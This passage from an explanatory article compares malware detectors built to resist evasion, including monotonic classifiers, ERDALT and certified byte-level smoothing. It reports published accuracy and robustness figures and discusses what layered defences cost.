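where x ≤ x′ means that no feature is larger in the list x than in the list x′. Raising a feature can therefore never lower the score.

Take the earlier scoring rule with weights of +3, +1 and −2 and a threshold of 4. An item with inputs (2, 1, 0) scores 7. If its maker adds two units of the third input, the score falls to 3 and the detector misses it. A monotonic version can't have negative weights, so suppose the third weight becomes 0:

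f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ + 0x₃

The item now scores 7 however much of the third input its maker adds, and adding either of the others raises the score.

The drawback is that the classifier can no longer count anything as evidence that an item is harmless. A harmless item with inputs (1, 1, 2) scores 0 under the original rule but 4 under the monotonic one, which is enough to flag it. Raising the threshold to 5 would prevent this false alarm, but the detector would then miss a malicious item with inputs (1, 1, 0).

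The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who removes or replaces malicious content, or malware that the detector never caught. It also applies to a file's features rather than to the file itself, and adding content to a file can lower some features. For example, a feature that measures the share of a file made up of a certain byte value falls when other bytes are added. A vendor therefore has to choose its features as carefully as its classifier.

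### What monotonic detectors cost in practice

In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018), Incer, Theodorides and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew every parameter and could make any number of easy changes. They examined 13 categories of features to judge which ones attackers could easily change and in which direction, and kept about half of the 200,000 features. One they kept was a digital signature from a trusted company, which a malware author can easily remove but not easily obtain.

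Incer and colleagues tested their monotonic classifier on 1.1 million programs from VirusTotal, training it on older scans and testing it on later ones. On average, it caught 61.9% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1.0%, while an ordinary classifier with all the features caught 74.6% at 0.9%. They describe the difference of about 13 percentage points as detection lost in exchange for security, though they didn't separate the effect of dropping features from that of the monotonic rule. At a stricter false-positive rate of about a third of 1%, one monotonic version caught 45.56% of malware, compared with 58.77% for an ordinary classifier.

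A detector with this guarantee can still go out of date. A monotonic classifier trained on scans up to March 2013 caught 57% of the malware that came next but only 44% of the malware from just over a year later. Its false-positive rate rose from 1.02% to 4.57% over the same period. The ordinary classifier's detection rate fell from 68% to 47%, which cut its lead over the monotonic one from 11 percentage points to 3.

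The guarantee also depends on correct assumptions about what attackers can't do. Microsoft lists several malware families whose makers obtained trusted certificates for signing their programs, often by impersonating real businesses. Incer and colleagues reduced this risk by trusting only well-known signers that had signed at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in their data. A criminal who stole one of these signers' certificates could still get round the guarantee.

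Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues at Kaspersky applied the idea to program behaviour in *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018). Their models read a log of a program's actions as it runs, and no new line can lower the score. On whole logs, an ordinary neural network had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.999998, and the monotonic versions had between 0.987 and 0.994. Out of every million pairs of one malicious and one harmless program, the ordinary network would score the harmless program higher in about two, and the best monotonic version in about 6,200. Chistyakov and colleagues give no detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate, so it is hard to tell what this difference would mean for customers.

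A product that protects a running computer can't wait for the whole log, because the program may already have done its damage by then. When Chistyakov and colleagues used the highest score that each program reached at any point, the ordinary network did little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.511 on 1,000 logs. The monotonic models did as well as before, because their highest score always comes at the end. The comparison somewhat favours the monotonic models, since the ordinary network had not been trained to score unfinished logs. A monotonic model may also be slow to detect malware. One piece of ransomware had a score that crossed the threshold only after about 350 recorded events.

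Incer and colleagues' work inspired Microsoft to add monotonic models to Defender's cloud service in late 2018. Microsoft runs them alongside its ordinary models because they detect less malware overall. One of the three monotonic models blocked malware that no other model blocked, on an average of 200,000 devices a month. This suggests that harmless-looking content in real malware often misleads ordinary models, whether or not the malware's makers have studied Defender. Microsoft gave no false-positive rates, and it kept the models on its own servers, so the deployment did not test whether publishing them would be safe.

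Even a small loss of accuracy can mean many more false alarms. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), monotonic classifiers averaged 99% accuracy on a small collection of PDF files, with a false-positive rate of just under 2%. An ordinary neural network had 99.9% accuracy and a false-positive rate of 0.07%.

### Attempts to lower the cost

Newer designs try to keep the guarantee while missing less malware. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, compared detectors on 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. They trained each detector on the first year, updated it every month and measured its performance over the last 30 months. The best-informed attacker knew the whole model and could add up to 100 pieces of harmless code to each malicious app. After these changes, all but one of the ordinary detectors missed at least 95% of the malware they had previously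 caught. Drebin's hardened version missed all of it. The monotonic detectors still caught all the malware they had caught before the changes.

The table gives each design's F1 score without an attack. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 100.

| Design | Ordinary version | Monotonic version |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 30.5 | 23.6 |
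| Decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| Neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 |
| Herzog and colleagues' design, MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 |

MalSets lost the least performance when made monotonic, and its monotonic version outperformed ten of the twelve existing detectors in the study. Linear models and standard neural networks add up the evidence from all of an app's features, so enough harmless evidence can outweigh the malicious evidence. MalSets keeps only the strongest evidence of each kind, which added features can't weaken, and combines it using weights that can't be negative.

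MalSets also reads every feature of an app, whereas the other detectors used a fixed list of 10,000. This matters because a monotonic detector can't score a malicious app above a harmless one that has all the same features. Herzog and colleagues put the share of malware affected at 32% with the fixed list and 3% with every feature.

The F1 score lost by choosing the monotonic version also depends on how many attackers adapt. In another test, the attacker altered every malicious app, and some of the altered apps went into the monthly updates. The ordinary version of MalSets learned to resist many of the attacks, but its F1 score fell from 48.1 to 36.7, slightly below the monotonic version's 38.4. A vendor that expected all attackers to behave like this would do better with the monotonic version, but one that expected hardly any to do so would give up nearly ten points for little benefit. Herzog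 and colleagues did not test attackers who remove or disguise malicious features.

Retraining on altered apps resembles adversarial training, in which a vendor deliberately adds altered malware to its training data. Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, note that this takes a lot of computation and requires the vendor to know what kinds of changes attackers make. It also gives no guarantee against changes very different from those in the training data, and an attacker who knew which changes the vendor had trained on could look for others.

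*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* uses altered malware differently, in a framework called ERDALT (Empirically Robust by Design with Adversarial Linear Transformation). Suppose attackers can replace item A with an equivalent item B. This lowers the count of A, so that count isn't a safe feature for a monotonic classifier, but the combined count of A and B stays the same. ERDALT learns combinations of features that none of the changes in its examples can lower, and passes them to a monotonic classifier.

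The researchers attacked each detector with eight automated methods, using 200 malicious files that it had originally caught. These detectors used the EMBER features.

| Detector | AUC | Files that resisted every attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 0.916 | 82.0% |
| Monotonic neural network | 0.874 | 71.5% |
| ERDALT | 0.930 | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | 0.855 | 100% |

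The monotonic network did worse than the ordinary one on both measures, probably because added content can lower many EMBER features. ERDALT did better on both. But the attacks used only the detectors' outputs and had a minute for each file, so the results are weak evidence of how the detectors would perform against an attacker who has the weights. ERDALT's robustness is provable only if its training examples include every effect that attackers' changes can have on the features.

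Choosing safer features by hand also made detection worse. Monotonic decision trees using 40 features that attackers would find hard to lower resisted every attack but had an AUC of only 0.762. Ordinary trees with the same features had an AUC of 0.923 and resisted 99% of the attacks, though their resistance was not guaranteed.

The paper also proves that any detector robust to a set of changes can be rewritten as a monotonic classifier with suitable features. This result is of limited use because the detector's own verdict could serve as the feature. The proof doesn't show how to find features that are both safe and accurate.

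A mistake in building a detector can also cancel its guarantee. Gibert and colleagues report that the makers of one network, supplied for a public competition, had barred negative weights, but the last step of the network's calculation undid the constraint. People who have a detector's weights can check for such mistakes.

### Certified robustness for detectors that read bytes

Some neural networks read a file's bytes directly instead of a list of features. Researchers have developed certified robustness for these networks, which is a proof that no change up to a certain size can alter the verdict on a particular file.

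Gibert and colleagues divide each file into equal chunks, classify every chunk separately and take a majority vote. Padding between the parts of the file keeps inserted content from shifting the other chunks. If m chunks count as malicious, b count as benign, and inserted content can affect at most Δ chunks, the verdict stays "malicious" as long as

m ≥ b + Δ

A file with 80 malicious votes and 20 benign ones is therefore still detected if the inserted content affects no more than 60 chunks. If the attacker overwrites existing content, each affected chunk can both remove a malicious vote and add a benign one, so the limit falls to 30.

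The table shows the share of files that one of their networks classified correctly and would provably still classify correctly after a change of the given size.

| Size of the change compared with the file | Inserted content | Overwritten content |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.27% | 94.77% |
| 20% | 93.68% | 88.21% |
| 50% | 85.57% | 0% |
| 90% | 43.06% | – |
| 100% | 0% | – |

On unaltered files, this network's accuracy fell from 96.96% to 96.06%, and Gibert and colleagues reported a loss of roughly two percentage points across their networks. A detector that is 96% accurate could still wrongly flag several per cent of harmless files, far more than vendors accept. The guarantee also ends when the inserted content is as large as the original file, and attackers can insert that much because malware has no fixed size.

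Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, certify a detector against any mixture of inserted, deleted and overwritten bytes. Like Giri and colleagues' detector, theirs takes a majority vote over many random versions of a file, in this case with most of the bytes deleted. Suppose the attacker overwrites r bytes and the detector deletes each byte with probability p. All the altered bytes then disappear with probability pʳ. If every vote on the original file was "malicious", the verdict is safe as long as

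pʳ ≥ ½

When p is 99.5%, the largest possible r is 138 bytes. On Huang and colleagues' main data set, the median guarantee at this setting was 137 bytes, or about 0.06% of the file, and accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.5%. Since the median is so close to the maximum, a better classifier would hardly increase it.

Deleting more bytes extends the guarantee but leaves less for the detector to examine. With 99.9% of bytes deleted, the median guarantee rose to 688 bytes, but accuracy fell to 83.7%. A guarantee of 5,000 bytes would require deleting about 99.986% of each file, leaving about 35 bytes of a 250-kilobyte program. Huang and colleagues raised the median for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes, with no further loss of accuracy, by requiring fewer votes for a "malicious" verdict. But Gibert and colleagues say that current attacks usually alter thousands of bytes.

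The loss of accuracy also varies between data sets. On a second data set, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 86.9% for a median guarantee of only 68 bytes.

### How these guarantees compare with a cipher's

Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the whole model and its source of randomness and has unlimited computing power. AES could not withstand such an attacker, who could try every key. The evidence also differs, because nobody has proved that AES is secure.

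| | Cipher such as AES | Monotonic detector | Certified byte-based detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker knows | Everything except the key | Everything | Everything |
| Attacker's computing power | Whatever is feasible | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| What the attacker may do | Choose messages and study the results | Add any amount of content | Make changes up to a certain size |
| What the guarantee covers | Every message | Malware the detector already catches | Files with enough votes to spare |
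| Reason for confidence | Failed attacks | Proof | Proof |

Cipher designers assume a limit on what the attacker can calculate, whereas the designers of these detectors assume a limit on how the attacker can change a file. The first assumption is realistic, because nobody can try 2¹²⁸ keys. But a malware author can change 200 bytes when the guarantee covers 137, or remove content when it covers only additions. Giri and colleagues' guarantee for feature-based detectors has a similar limit.

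### Whether layers make up for weak parts

Vendors can reply that no single model has to withstand a fully informed attacker, because other layers will catch what it misses. Chistyakov and Andreev say that behavioural analysis will still detect a file that fools the model examining its contents, but they give no figures.

Suppose a detector has three layers that each miss 40% of altered malware. If their misses were independent, 6.4% would get past all three (0.4³), but if they all missed the same files, 40% would. An attacker who knew every layer would look for changes that fooled all of them at once, so a vendor can't calculate the combined miss rate by multiplying the individual rates.

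Incer and colleagues tested a detector that flags a file if either an ordinary classifier or a monotonic one does. It caught about 73% of malware at a false-positive rate of about 1%. The monotonic classifier alone caught 56%, and an attacker limited to easy changes could not evade it. The other 17% depended on the ordinary classifier, which such an attacker could evade. Here S is at least 27% and F is at most 44%, so publishing the whole detector would let through at most 17 more of every 100 malicious files.

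This works because the monotonic classifier can block a file by itself. If the vendor averaged the two classifiers' scores, a low score from the ordinary one could cancel a high score from the monotonic one. Microsoft feeds its models' results into another classifier but does not say whether a monotonic model can always block a file alone.

Each layer also adds false alarms. Incer and colleagues' two classifiers had false-positive rates of 0.56% and 0.79% separately and 1.10% combined. To add layers without increasing false alarms, a vendor has to raise the thresholds, so each layer catches less malware.

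Other evidence is less encouraging. Ponte and colleagues' three-layer research detector became easier to evade as attackers learned more about its parts. Demetrio says attacks prepared on research models also affect commercial antivirus products. Hand-written rules can be fragile too. Huang and colleagues found that 83% of matches from one commercial rule set depended on fewer than 128 bytes of the file. None of these studies tested a commercial product against attackers who knew every layer.

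A vendor with a detector like Incer and colleagues' combination could publish the monotonic layer and keep the ordinary one on its servers. Outsiders could then check the guarantee for the monotonic layer, which caught about three-quarters of the malware the combination detected. Attackers might use the public layer to guess what the private one had learned, so the vendor would need to test how much that helped them.
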